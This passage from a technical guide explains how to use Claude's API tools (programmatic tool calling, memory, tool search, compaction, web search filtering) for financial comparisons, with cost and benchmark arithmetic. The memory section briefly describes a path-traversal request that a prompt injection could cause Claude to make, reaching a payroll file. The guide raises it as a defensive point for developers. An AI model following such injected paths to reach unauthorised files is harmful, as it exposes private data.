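| Euros read as dollars, at $1.20 per euro | 833 | 14.4 | 4,320 |
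| A subsidiary instead of the whole group | 950 | 12.6 | 3,789 |

None of these multiples is absurd, so the analyst probably wouldn't spot the mistake by looking at the result.

To check how a data provider defines EBITDA, the analyst can ask Claude for operating profit, depreciation and amortisation as separate figures and add them up in Excel. If the total doesn't match the provider's EBITDA, someone has made an adjustment. Retailers need extra care because they rent so many shops. American accounting rules deduct much of the rent from EBITDA and international rules deduct little of it, so a European retailer can look more profitable than an identical American one. If rent isn't deducted from EBITDA, enterprise value should include the lease debt.

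Fiscal-year labels such as "FY2025" are unreliable. Walmart calls the year that ended on 31 January 2026 fiscal 2026, while Home Depot calls the year that ended one day later fiscal 2025. It's safer to ask for the period's end date. In the example, the target reports by calendar year and the peer's year ends in June. The peer earned 900 in the year to June 2025 and 1,100 in the following year. Averaging the two gives 1,000 for calendar 2025. That is correct here, but averaging can give the wrong figure for retailers, which earn a lot of their profit before Christmas. It's better to add up the four quarters from January to December.

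The peer's enterprise value and EBITDA have to be in the same currency, but the target's figures can be in a different one because the multiple is a ratio. The analyst should ask for a currency code with every figure, because a missing code can make two providers seem to define EBITDA differently. For example, at $1.20 per euro, an EBITDA of 1,000 in euros is the same amount as one of 1,200 in dollars. Analysts usually convert EBITDA at the year's average exchange rate and enterprise value at the rate on the valuation date.

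**Companies.** A group and its main subsidiary can have almost the same name. For S&P's data, Kensho recommends identifying a company by its Capital IQ company number first, then its ticker symbol, then two kinds of securities code (ISIN and CUSIP), and its legal name last. The analyst can ask Claude to show the full name, country and identifier of the company it has found before fetching any figures. The analyst can also quickly compare the revenue with the company's annual report, which would catch the subsidiary in the table.

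### Fixed values, refreshable formulas and labels

When Claude puts a figure from a connector into a cell, it normally enters a fixed number, which won't change if the provider later corrects the figure. A formula from the provider's own Excel add-in, such as S&P's `=CIQ` or FactSet's `=FDS`, can be refreshed to fetch the figure again. Daloopa also has an add-in for updating models.

For a valuation that a board will vote on, a fixed number is usually better because it keeps the price from changing between the memo and the meeting. Refreshable formulas suit a sheet that someone checks every week, but a colleague without the provider's add-in may see errors, and an update can change a result without anyone noticing. The analyst could also keep fixed numbers and ask Claude to fetch them again each week. This works only if the sheet records exactly what Claude fetched the first time, because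 otherwise Claude may choose a different data series.

Whichever the analyst chooses, each figure needs labels next to it. A small input sheet for the example could look like this, with the headings in row 1:

| Row | A: Figure | B: Value | C: Currency | D: Period | E: Definition | F: Source and company ID | G: Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Peer's enterprise value | 12,000 | USD | 30 Nov 2026 | Shares + debt − cash | Provider A, 1234 | 1 Dec 2026 |
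| 3 | Peer's EBITDA | 1,000 | USD | Jan–Dec 2025 | Unadjusted | Provider A, 1234 | 1 Dec 2026 |
| 4 | Target's EBITDA | 300 | USD | Jan–Dec 2025 | Unadjusted | Target's accounts | 1 Dec 2026 |

The period a figure covers and the date it was retrieved need separate columns. Kensho updates some S&P datasets daily and others weekly or monthly, so a figure that Claude fetched this morning may be a few weeks old.

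Separate columns have an advantage over comments, because formulas can read them. Instead of just calculating `=B2/B3*B4`, the analyst can write:

`=IF(AND(C2=C3,D3=D4,E3=E4),B2/B3*B4,"Check labels")`

The cell shows 3,600 only if the peer's two figures share a currency and the two EBITDA figures share a period and a definition. If a colleague replaces the 1,000 with an adjusted 1,200 and labels it correctly, the cell shows "Check labels" instead of 3,000. The same message may appear when labels differ only in spelling, which takes a few seconds to fix.

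To avoid asking for the labels every time, the analyst can put a rule in the Instructions field in the add-in's settings, such as "For every figure from a connector, fill in the currency, the exact period, the definition, the provider, the company ID and the date you fetched it. If you don't know one of these, write 'unknown'." Without the last sentence, Claude may guess, for instance by labeling a figure "unadjusted" just because the provider's data doesn't list any adjustments.

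The analyst should open the source for the most important figures. Daloopa's links go to the original documents. S&P's links, which cover public companies' accounts, go to the filing inside Capital IQ Pro, so it helps to note the filing's name and page for colleagues who can't log in.

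## Calling tools from code and the other API tools

Getting one figure from Daloopa can take Claude three tool calls. That hardly matters to an analyst who wants only one, but a program built on the API may make hundreds of calls in a single job. At that scale, the way Claude calls its tools affects the bill and the quality of the answer.

### The cost of ordinary tool calls

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* uses the example of checking whether 20 employees have stayed within their expense budgets. In ordinary tool use, Claude requests the first employee's expenses and stops. The developer's program looks them up and sends them back with the whole conversation so far. Claude reads all of it, requests the second employee's expenses, and so on. After 20 lookups, Claude has run 21 times and the context window contains 20 expense lists, although Claude only needs the names of the employees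 who overspent.

The cost grows faster than the number of calls, because Claude rereads the earlier results on every pass. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up P tokens, each result takes up R tokens and there are n calls, Claude reads roughly this many tokens in total:

(n + 1) × P + R × n × (n + 1) / 2

If P is 5,000 and R is 2,000, twenty calls use 105,000 + 420,000 = 525,000 tokens, which cost about $1.58 with Sonnet 4.6.

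This is the worst case, because Claude can also request several ordinary tool calls in one pass. If it requests all 20 together, it reads only 2P + nR = 50,000 tokens, which costs 15 cents. Caching reduces the cost further, since cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models. But the 40,000 tokens of expense lines still enter the context window, and Claude still has to add up hundreds of amounts, which a short program would do more reliably.

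### How programmatic tool calling works

With programmatic tool calling, Claude writes that short program. The process has five steps:

1. The developer includes the code execution tool in the request and marks the expense tool as one that code may call.
2. Claude writes a Python script that uses the expense tool as an ordinary function.
3. The script runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. When it reaches a tool call, it pauses, and the API sends the call to the developer's program.
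4. The developer's program looks up the expenses and returns them. They go to the script, and Claude doesn't read them.
5. The script continues until the next call or the end. Claude then reads only what the script has printed.

For the expense check, the script could look like this:

```python
import json

team = json.loads(await get_team({"department": "sales"}))
for person in team:
    items = json.loads(await get_expenses({"employee_id": person["id"], "quarter": "2026-Q3"}))
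    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if spent > person["limit"]:
        print(person["name"], spent, person["limit"])
```

If three people overspent, Claude reads three lines. The whole job takes about 12,000 input tokens and costs about 4 cents, assuming the code tool and the script add 1,000 tokens to each pass.

The developer's program still has to answer a request for every employee. The saving comes from not running the model between those requests. A script can also start several calls at once, in which case the program must return all the results in one message. That message can't contain any other text, and it has to include the container's ID and the same list of tools as before. If a result takes longer than about four minutes, the script gets a timeout error, and Claude usually tries the call again.

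The container has no internet access, so the script can only get company data through these pauses. This improves security because the password for the expense system can stay in the developer's program.

### Choosing who may call a tool

The developer controls this with a field called `allowed_callers` in each tool's definition:

| Value | How Claude should call the tool |
|---|---|
| `["direct"]` (the default) | Only with ordinary tool calls |
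| `["code_execution_20260120"]` | Only from code |
| `["direct", "code_execution_20260120"]` | Either way |

The second value suits a tool that looks up expenses. A tool that sends an email to someone's manager should probably keep the default, so that Claude considers each email separately instead of sending 20 from a loop. Anthropic describes the field as guidance for Claude, so it doesn't replace a permission check in the developer's own program. Each call includes a `caller` field that shows whether it came from code.

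Claude writes the script before it has seen any results, so the tool's description needs to explain the tool's output format. If the description gives the wrong name for a field, the script crashes and Claude can fix it. But if the expense tool returns only the first 100 items per person, the totals will be too low, the script may print nothing, and Claude will report that everyone is within budget. With ordinary tool calls, Claude might have noticed that several lists stopped at exactly 100. A developer can reduce this risk by asking Claude to have the script print how many people and expense items it checked.

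### When programmatic tool calling pays

Anthropic has published three later measurements, all from its own tests or customers:

| Workload | Result with programmatic tool calling |
|---|---|
| A project-management benchmark with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
| τ²-bench, a test of customer service for airlines, retailers and telecom companies | About 8% higher cost, same scores |
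| Customers' API requests with 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20–40% fewer tokens |

On τ²-bench, Claude makes only one or two calls per turn, one after another. It often has to read a booking before deciding what to do with it, so a script can't skip the pass through the model. The customer figures may be better than an average developer's, because developers are more likely to turn the feature on when it suits their work.

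The expense example gives a rough break-even point. The code tool's description and the script add a fixed number of tokens, F, which was about 2,000 in that example. For calls that Claude could have requested together, the method saves money once n × R is greater than F plus the tokens the script prints. That takes two calls with expense lists of 2,000 tokens each, and more than 20 with order statuses of 100 tokens each. If Claude would otherwise have made the calls one at a time, the method saves money sooner, because each skipped pass also avoids rereading the instructions and all the earlier results.

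A 38% cut in input tokens reduces the total bill by less than 38%, because output tokens are billed too. If input makes up 84% of the bill, as in the web fetch example at Sonnet 4.6's prices, the bill falls by about 32%. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that ten direct calls use about ten times as many tokens as ten calls from code. That would be a 90% saving, far more than Anthropic measured on the 75-tool benchmark, so it's better to treat the rule as a best case. Anthropic advises comparing billed input tokens with and without `allowed_callers` on a sample of real requests, but comparing total cost is better because the scripts Claude writes are billed as output.

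### Limits of programmatic tool calling

The most important limit for financial data is that code can't call tools from the API's MCP connector, which links the API directly to an MCP server without going through the developer's program. A script therefore can't use the connector to fetch the revenue of 50 companies from a provider's MCP server. As one workaround, the developer's program can connect to the server itself and offer Claude an ordinary tool that passes the calls on.

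Claude also can't operate a screen or browser from these scripts, and tool results have to be text, so a tool that returns scanned receipts as images won't work. The method doesn't support strict mode, which guarantees that a tool call matches the tool's definition. Each call from a script counts separately toward the developer's rate limits, so a loop over 5,000 stores can hit them quickly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, doesn't support the method. Web search with dynamic filtering uses the same technique, with Anthropic's search tool in place of the developer's.

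### Code execution

Code execution is also useful without programmatic tool calling. A developer can upload the analyst's sales table and ask which stores lost money in every quarter. Claude then writes and runs Python to analyse the table, and can chart the result. Anthropic gives each container one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space, which is plenty for a 5,000-row table.

Anthropic charges for the container's time, with a five-minute minimum, unless the request also includes web search or web fetch. Each organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month, enough for 18,600 runs of the minimum length. After that an hour costs 5 cents, so the tokens will usually cost far more than the container. If the request includes a file, Anthropic charges for the time even if Claude never runs any code.

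Claude can't install extra packages because the container is offline. The container comes with common Python libraries, such as pandas for data analysis and openpyxl for Excel files, but a script that needs a company's private library will fail. The developer receives only the files that Claude saves in a special output folder. If Claude saves a chart somewhere else, it may report success even though the developer gets nothing. The chart is still in the container, and the developer can ask for it in a follow-up request that includes the container's ID. Without the ID, the new request starts in an empty container.

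When developers already let Claude run commands on their own computers, code execution gives it a second place to run code, and it sometimes looks for a file in the wrong one. Anthropic recommends telling Claude in its instructions that the two don't share files or variables. Web search and web fetch can cause the same confusion because they turn on code execution automatically.

### Memory

Claude keeps its notes for later conversations in a directory called `/memories`. As Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains, Claude only requests operations such as viewing, creating, editing or deleting a file. The developer's program carries them out and determines where the notes are stored.

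When a developer turns the tool on, the API automatically instructs Claude to look at its memory before doing anything else, and to record its progress in case the context window is reset. In Anthropic's example, Claude gets a customer service ticket, finds a file of guidelines in its memory and reads it before drafting a reply. The program that compares the retailer with its competitor every Monday could also use memory. If Claude records in the first week that the competitor's financial year ends in June, it doesn't have to work that out again the next week.

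A wrong note also carries over. If Claude records that the competitor's EBITDA is unadjusted when it is adjusted, every later comparison may repeat the mistake. It helps to have Claude write down the source and date of each fact, and to delete old files regularly. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted memory that entered beta in April 2026. It makes such errors easier to trace by recording which session each note came from, and it lets developers restore an earlier version. This memory is part of a separate service in which Anthropic runs the whole agent for the customer.

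The developer's program also has to check the file paths that Claude requests. The path `/memories/../payroll.csv` starts with the right directory but leads out of it, so a program that doesn't check the path could give Claude the payroll file. Claude might request such a path by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Anthropic says Claude usually refuses to save sensitive information, but recommends that developers who need a stronger guarantee add their own filter.

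### Tool search

Claude normally reads the definition of every available tool at the start of a request. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that the definitions for five common workplace services, including GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens. That's more than a quarter of a 200,000-token context window, and without caching it costs 16.5 cents each time Sonnet 4.6 reads them. Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

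With tool search, the developer adds `defer_loading: true` to the tool definitions Claude doesn't need at the start. Claude first sees only the search tool and the tools without that setting, ideally the three to five it uses most. When Claude needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions of the deferred ones, and the API loads up to five matching definitions by default. Anthropic says this typically cuts the tokens used by definitions by more than 85%, which would leave about 8,000 of the 55,000. The API adds the new definitions at the point in the conversation where Claude finds them, so the cached text before them stays valid.

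A developer who offers Claude all 81 tools from FactSet, PitchBook, LSEG and Moody's would be well past the point where accuracy drops. It's hard to predict how many tokens tool search would save. Anthropic estimates in one guide that 50 tools use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, but *Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) says that 50 or more can use over 100,000. At those rates, 81 tools could use about 16,000 to 160,000, so the developer should count the tokens. Tool search works with the API's MCP connector, where one setting can defer a whole server's tools.

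Claude can search for tools with a text pattern or with a query in ordinary English. The second method uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. Neither method matches synonyms by itself. If an analyst asks about "turnover" and the right tool's description only mentions "revenue", Claude may search for the wrong word, get an empty list, and tell the user that no such tool exists. Developers can help by adding users' own words to the tool descriptions and listing the available kinds of tools in the instructions. They can also build a search that compares meanings and connect it to the same system.

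Anthropic claims that accuracy stays high "even across thousands of tools", but it doesn't give a figure. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a benchmark with tens of thousands of tools, compared models that had to search for tools with models that received the right ones in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5 did almost as well when it had to search, while smaller models did not get the full benefit of the tools. Even the most advanced models struggled in complex business systems. Newer models may do much better, but these results suggest that finding the right tools isn't enough, because the model also has to combine them correctly.

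GitHub turns on tool search by default in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant, for both Claude and OpenAI models. When a model has fewer than ten tools, the extra search usually isn't worthwhile.

### Tool use examples

A tool's definition includes a schema, a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The schema can require a period to be text without making clear whether to write "FY2025", "2025" or "2025-12-31". Developers can show Claude the right format by adding sample inputs in a field called `input_examples`. A tool that fetches a company's accounts might have this one:

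`{"company_id": "1234", "period_end": "2025-12-31", "currency": "USD"}`

A second example without the currency would show Claude that it can omit that input. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a simple example adds about 20 to 50 tokens and a complex one 100 to 200. Three complex examples for each of 81 tools would therefore add 24,000 to 49,000 tokens, so it makes sense to write them only for tools that Claude has trouble with. Anthropic considers a detailed description far more important than examples and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool.

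The API rejects the whole request if an example doesn't match the schema, but it doesn't check whether a valid example is a good one. If every example has "USD" as the currency, Claude may choose dollars for a European retailer too, so the examples should vary in the inputs that matter. Examples don't work with tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search and code execution.

Developers may also have trouble combining examples with tool search. In June 2026, Anthropic still warned that the two were incompatible, but the warning was gone by November. A developer who needs both should test them together first.

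### The figures from the beta

When Anthropic released three of these tools in beta in November 2025, it published more impressive figures than most of those in its current documentation. This table compares the figures in Anthropic's original engineering post with the later ones:

| Tool | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic tool calling | 37% fewer tokens; at least 19 fewer model passes for 20 calls | 38% fewer input tokens on one benchmark; 8% higher cost on another |
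| Tool search | 85% fewer tokens; accuracy up from 49% to 74% | Over 85% fewer tokens; no accuracy figure |
| Tool use examples | Accuracy up from 72% to 90% | No accuracy figure |

The token savings are fairly believable because they have barely changed, although all the figures come from Anthropic. The accuracy gains are a weaker guide to what a developer would see today, because a newer model that picks the right tool 90% of the time without help can't gain another 25 percentage points. Programmatic tool calling is the only one of the three tools that made things worse in a result Anthropic has published.

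### Context compaction

Even with these tools, a long job can fill the context window. Compaction frees space by replacing the older part of a conversation with a summary. Anthropic released it in beta with Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and it was still in beta when other tools left beta on 17 February.

In the original version, the developer sets a limit in tokens. When a conversation exceeds it, Claude writes a summary, the API puts it in a special block, and Claude continues from there, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. On later requests, the API drops everything before the block. Without caching, replacing 150,000 tokens of conversation with a 3,000-token summary saves 44 cents on each later pass with Sonnet 4.6.

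A summary can leave out details that matter later. Claude might keep the competitor's EBITDA of 1,200 but drop the fact that it is adjusted, and then compare it with an unadjusted figure. Developers can write their own instructions for the summary, such as "Keep the currency, period and definition of every figure." They can also have Claude save these details with the memory tool, since compaction doesn't change the files it stores. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build agents, the summary may also leave out tools that Claude found through tool search, and Claude then has to search for them again.

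Anthropic has since added a version in which the developer's program decides when to compact. It can keep the latest messages word for word and prepare the summary in the background while Claude keeps working. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends this version wherever it's available, but both versions were still in beta in November 2026.

If old tool results are the main problem, a summary may be unnecessary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler feature that deletes old results and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged.

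### Which tool for which problem

It's best to add these tools one at a time, because each has its own drawbacks and it's otherwise hard to see which one helped.

| Problem | Tool to try first | When it won't help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude makes many similar lookups or reads long results for a few facts | Programmatic tool calling | Claude has to think about each result before the next call |
| Claude gets calculations wrong or has to analyse a file | Code execution | The code needs the internet or an unusual package |
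| Claude has to work out the same facts in every conversation | Memory | The facts change often |
| Tool definitions use over 10,000 tokens, or Claude picks the wrong tool | Tool search | The descriptions lack the words Claude searches for |
| Claude picks the right tool but fills in the inputs wrongly | Tool use examples | Anthropic runs the tool |
| A long conversation is close to filling the context window | Compaction | Claude needs the exact wording of old messages |
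| Old tool results fill the context window | Context editing | Claude needs those results again |

The Monday comparison probably needs only two of these API tools. Programmatic tool calling can collect every store's sales and print the company's total margin, and memory can keep the competitor's financial year and its definition of EBITDA. The program has only a handful of tools and starts a new conversation each week, so tool search and compaction would add complexity for little benefit.

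## Searching the web with dynamic filtering

The Monday comparison also needs the competitor's latest profit margin, which Claude has to find on the web. The search can use more tokens than the rest of the job because most of the text on a typical web page is irrelevant to the question. Dynamic filtering removes much of that text before Claude reads it.

### How filtering changes a search

In basic search, Claude writes a query, the API runs it, and every result goes into the context window. Claude may then search again or fetch whole pages, and that text stays in the window too, even if the answer is one number on one page.

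Dynamic filtering applies programmatic tool calling to the search. Claude's script runs the search and prints only the parts of the results that look relevant, and Claude then answers the question or writes another script. Because the search tool is Anthropic's own, the developer's program doesn't have to supply any results along the way. Web fetch works the same way. The core of a script that looks for the competitor's margin on a page could be as simple as this:

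```python
for paragraph in page_text.split("\n"):
    if "operating margin" in paragraph.lower() and "2026" in paragraph:
        print(paragraph)
```

If two short paragraphs match, Claude reads perhaps 200 tokens instead of the 25,000 on a long page.

Claude also decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, it searches for things that change, such as prices and news, and answers from memory when asked about established facts. Developers can instruct it to search more or less often. The Monday program should tell Claude to search every time, since a margin recalled from memory could be more than a year old.

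### A minimal request

A request with both web tools can be this short:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-sonnet-4-6",
  "max_tokens": 4096,
  "tools": [
    {"type": "web_search_20260318", "name": "web_search"},
    {"type": "web_fetch_20260318", "name": "web_fetch"}
  ],
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "What was Home Depot's operating margin last fiscal year?"}
  ]
}
```

On launch day, Anthropic's example also had a beta header, `code-execution-web-tools-2026-02-09`. Web search needed no such header, according to the company's changelog for the same day, and Anthropic later removed it from the example. Developers who copied the original code can delete that line.

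The tools have also gained new versions since February:

| Version | What it added |
|---|---|
| `web_search_20250305`, `web_fetch_20250910` | Basic search and fetch |
| `web_search_20260209`, `web_fetch_20260209` | Dynamic filtering |
| `web_fetch_20260309` | An option to skip cached copies of pages |
| `web_search_20260318`, `web_fetch_20260318` | An option to leave raw results out of the response |

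The date in a version's name can differ from the date it was announced, as with the March 18 versions, which Anthropic announced on 11 June. In May, Anthropic improved the data that web search returns from filings with the SEC, the American stock market regulator. This should help with questions about listed competitors.

Filtering works with Claude 4.6 and later models, but not on every cloud platform. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of its web fetch guide, notes that Microsoft Foundry deployments hosted on Azure support only the basic fetch tool.

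### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tested web search on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without filtering, and with no other tools enabled. Filtering improved all four scores:

| Benchmark | Model | Without filtering | With filtering | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (accuracy) | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
| BrowseComp (accuracy) | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
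| DeepsearchQA (F1) | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepsearchQA (F1) | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, each with one short answer that is deliberately hard to find. One published example asks for a humorous fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, got help from selfless ascetics, and had a TV show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. If Anthropic ran every question, Sonnet 4.6 got about 168 more right with filtering, a gain of about 13 percentage points. Chance would typically move the difference by about two points, so the gain is almost certainly real. Even with filtering, Sonnet got more than half of the questions wrong.

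DeepsearchQA has 900 research questions in 17 fields, and each asks for a complete list of answers. Suppose ten retailers opened shops in Poland last year. Claude names eight retailers, and six of them are correct. Its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the correct answers that it found, is 6/10, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 67%

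A model can't get a high F1 by listing only a few safe answers. If Claude named just one of the ten retailers, its precision would be 100%, but its recall would be 10% and its F1 only 18%. Anthropic published only the F1 scores, so it isn't clear whether filtering made the lists more complete or removed wrong answers. An analyst who needs every competitor on the list would care mostly about recall.

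Anthropic advertised an average improvement of 11%, and The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills* repeated the figure. The 11% is the average gain in percentage points: (13.3 + 16.3 + 6.8 + 7.5) / 4 = 11.0. The gains relative to the scores without filtering were 40%, 36%, 13% and 11%, or 25% on average, so the advertised number understates the improvement. But any average of accuracy and F1 is hard to interpret, so the benchmark that most resembles the task at hand is a better guide.

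Most office questions are much easier than these, and filtering can't improve accuracy much when the first search result already contains the answer. But Anthropic expects similar gains on complex searches, such as checking citations or going through technical documentation. It also quotes Quora, which found Opus 4.6 with filtering more accurate than other leading models in its internal tests. This compares different models, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from filtering.

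### Higher scores for the same model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 gives a BrowseComp score of 74.01%, compared with 46.6% in the launch post. For the higher score, Claude also had web fetch and could call its tools from code. It ran at maximum effort and compacted its context every 50,000 tokens, which let it use up to 10 million tokens on a question.

The token budget explains only part of the gap. With a limit of one million tokens, Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.69%, 18 points above the launch result. Raising the limit to ten million added another nine points. Ten million input tokens would cost $30 at Sonnet 4.6's uncached price, which few companies would want to spend on an ordinary question. With one agent handing out work to several others, the score rose to 82.07%. On DeepsearchQA, the single-agent F1 was 89.2%, compared with 59.4% in the launch post. A developer who sends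 the minimal request above shouldn't expect any of these higher scores.

Anthropic originally reported that Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.72% on BrowseComp. In March 2026 it found nine more questions that Sonnet had solved in unintended ways, and marked them wrong. It also lowered Opus 4.6's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It did not change the figures in the launch post, so those may still include a few such answers.

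Newer models do considerably better. In October 2026, Steel.dev listed these scores, mostly from the developers' own tests:

| System | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (four agents working in parallel) | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% |

Scores on BrowseComp are above 90%, so it can't show much difference between search methods unless the tester limits how much the model may search. OpenRouter set such limits in *BrowseComp*, an outside test of Claude Opus 5 from August 2026. With the same model and search engine, accuracy was 35.8% with one search turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. The average cost per question rose from 14 cents to 99 cents.

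Opus 5 had no code tools in that test and couldn't open full pages. It read only short excerpts from the search results, yet it came close to the 90.8% that Anthropic reported with code and a budget of 10 million tokens. This suggests a current model can do very well without writing its own filters if the search engine already returns short excerpts and the model can search often enough. But OpenRouter didn't use Anthropic's search tool, so the test doesn't show what filtering would add to that tool. Anthropic says in its current guide that filtering reduces token use on search-heavy requests, but gives no accuracy figure for newer models.

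### Why fewer tokens can cost more

Filtering reduced input tokens by 24% on average in Anthropic's test. But Claude has to write the filtering scripts, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore also compared token totals weighted by price. The weighted total fell for Sonnet on both benchmarks but rose for Opus. Since the price ratio is the same for both models, Opus probably wrote more code for each input token it saved.

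Suppose a research question takes 100,000 input tokens without filtering. At Sonnet 4.6's prices, the break-even point is easy to work out:

- Saving 24% of the input saves 24,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.072.
- Claude can write $0.072 / $15 × 1,000,000 = 4,800 extra output tokens before the saving is gone.

Filtering reduces token costs as long as Claude writes less than one extra token for every five it avoids reading. The same ratio applies to Sonnet 5, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

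Filtering saves the most when each page is new to the conversation, because repeat reads of cached text cost a tenth as much. If the 24,000 tokens would have been repeat reads, filtering them out would save only 0.7 cents, and 480 extra output tokens would cancel that saving.

Web search also has a fee of $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, which filtering doesn't reduce. In this example, the task takes ten searches and 3,000 output tokens without filtering:

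| Set-up | Input tokens | Output tokens | Searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 100,000 ($0.300) | 3,000 ($0.045) | 10 ($0.10) | $0.445 |
| Filtering, short scripts | 76,000 ($0.228) | 5,000 ($0.075) | 10 ($0.10) | $0.403 |
| Filtering, long scripts | 76,000 ($0.228) | 7,800 ($0.117) | 10 ($0.10) | $0.445 |
| Filtering, short scripts and more searches | 76,000 ($0.228) | 5,000 ($0.075) | 15 ($0.15) | $0.453 |

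In the second row, a 24% cut in input tokens lowers the bill by only 9%. In the last row, five extra searches more than cancel the saving. A script could easily run that many extra searches, because it can run several in a loop without adding much to the context window.

Anthropic doesn't charge for searches that fail, and web fetch has no fee beyond the tokens. If the developer already knows the address of the competitor's results page, it's cheaper to put the address in the request and have Claude fetch it.

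Filtering can be worthwhile even when it costs more. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 got 36% more questions right with filtering, so its cost per correct answer fell unless the total cost rose by more than 36%. Anthropic hasn't published how much the cost rose.

### Choosing the search settings

**Direct search.** Setting `"allowed_callers": ["direct"]` on a web tool turns filtering off. This makes sense for questions answered by a single fact, which typically take one to three searches and leave little for a script to filter out. Claude Haiku 4.5 can't call tools from code, so the API rejects its requests without this setting. Companies that require zero data retention also have to search directly.

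**Domain lists.** A developer can limit Claude to certain sites with `allowed_domains` or exclude sites with `blocked_domains`, but can't use both in one request. For the Monday comparison, the first list might contain `sec.gov` and the competitor's own site. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains the format:

| Entry | Effect |
|---|---|
| `example.com` | Covers the site and all its subdomains |
| `docs.example.com` | Covers only that subdomain |
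| `example.com/blog` | Works for web search but never matches in web fetch |
| `*.example.com` | Causes an error |
| `https://example.com` | Also wrong, because entries must leave out `https://` |

The third entry, `example.com/blog`, is the riskiest. If a developer blocks it for both web search and web fetch, Claude won't find the blog through search but can still fetch pages from it. If the same entry is in web fetch's list of allowed domains, Claude can't fetch anything from the site. It's safest to use whole domains for web fetch. Developers should also watch for lookalike letters, since a domain name with a Cyrillic "а" instead of a Latin "a" is a different domain.

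**Search limits.** The `max_uses` setting limits the number of searches in one turn, including failed ones. Comparing several companies can take ten or more searches, so a limit of five may be too low. If Claude exceeds the limit with a direct search, it gets an error instead of results. If a script exceeds it, the whole script stops with an error, and Claude may lose results the script hadn't printed yet.

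One turn can take several requests. The API sometimes pauses a long search, and the developer's program has to send the paused response back before Claude can continue. A turn also takes another request when Claude calls one of the developer's own tools and the program sends back the result. Direct searches from earlier requests in the turn still count toward the `max_uses` limit, but their filtered searches don't. With `max_uses` set to 5, a turn of three requests can include 15 filtered searches and cost 15 cents in fees, three times what the developer probably intended.

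To enforce a real limit on searches, the program can add up `web_search_requests` from the usage data in each response and stop when the total is too high. It should also limit how many times it continues a paused turn, and send the container's ID each time.

A failed search still returns HTTP status 200, which normally means success, so the program has to look for an error code inside the response. A search that finds nothing isn't an error and returns an empty list of results, so a domain list that is too narrow can make it seem that the web has no information on the topic.

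### When the filter drops the answer

The script above prints a paragraph only if it contains both "operating margin" and "2026". It would miss the figure if the competitor wrote "EBIT margin", or if the year were in a heading above the table. It could also print the right sentence but omit a footnote saying that the margin excludes the cost of closing shops. The missing footnote is the worst of the three mistakes because Claude would have a plausible number and no reason to look further, whereas it can try other words when the script finds nothing.

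With basic search, the footnote would at least be in the context window, though Claude might overlook it among 25,000 tokens of other text. Anthropic's results suggest that filtering helps more often than it hurts on hard questions, but they don't show how many questions Claude got right without filtering and wrong with it.

Developers can reduce the risk with a few instructions:

- Search for several names for the same measure.
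- Print the whole section around a match, including headings, units and footnotes.
- Print the number of matches, and read the start of the page if there are none.
- Fetch the full page without a filter before giving an important figure.

The last instruction works only if the developer allows both direct calls and calls from code on the web fetch tool, with `["direct", "code_execution_20260120"]`. By default, the newer versions can be called only from code.

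Some text is missing before the filter runs. Web fetch can't read content that a page loads with JavaScript, so the filter may get little more than a title. The `max_content_tokens` setting can also cut off a long page before its main content. In rhyannonjoy's test, described in *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a limit of 5,000 tokens cut the page off partway through the navigation menu, before the tutorial began.

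Web fetch may also return an old copy of a page, which could be a problem on the Monday after the competitor publishes new results. Anthropic added a `use_cache` setting to the March 2026 versions so developers can ask for a fresh copy.

### A trial on the developer's own queries

Anthropic recommends that developers test filtering on searches typical of their own product. A reasonable start is 40 real questions, some simple and some that require reading many pages, with answers that someone has already checked. The developer runs each question once with filtering and once with direct search, changing only `allowed_callers` on the web tools. The model, tool versions, domain lists and instructions should stay the same.

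For Sonnet 4.6 without caching, the cost of each run is:

(3 × input tokens + 15 × output tokens) / 1,000,000 + 0.01 × searches

If a turn takes several requests, the developer has to add up the usage from all of them.

The accuracy comparison depends only on the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose filtering is right on seven of these and direct search on two. If the methods were equally accurate, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. With 80 questions and a split of 14 to 4, that probability falls to about 3%. Running both methods on all 80 questions costs about $72 at 45 cents per run.

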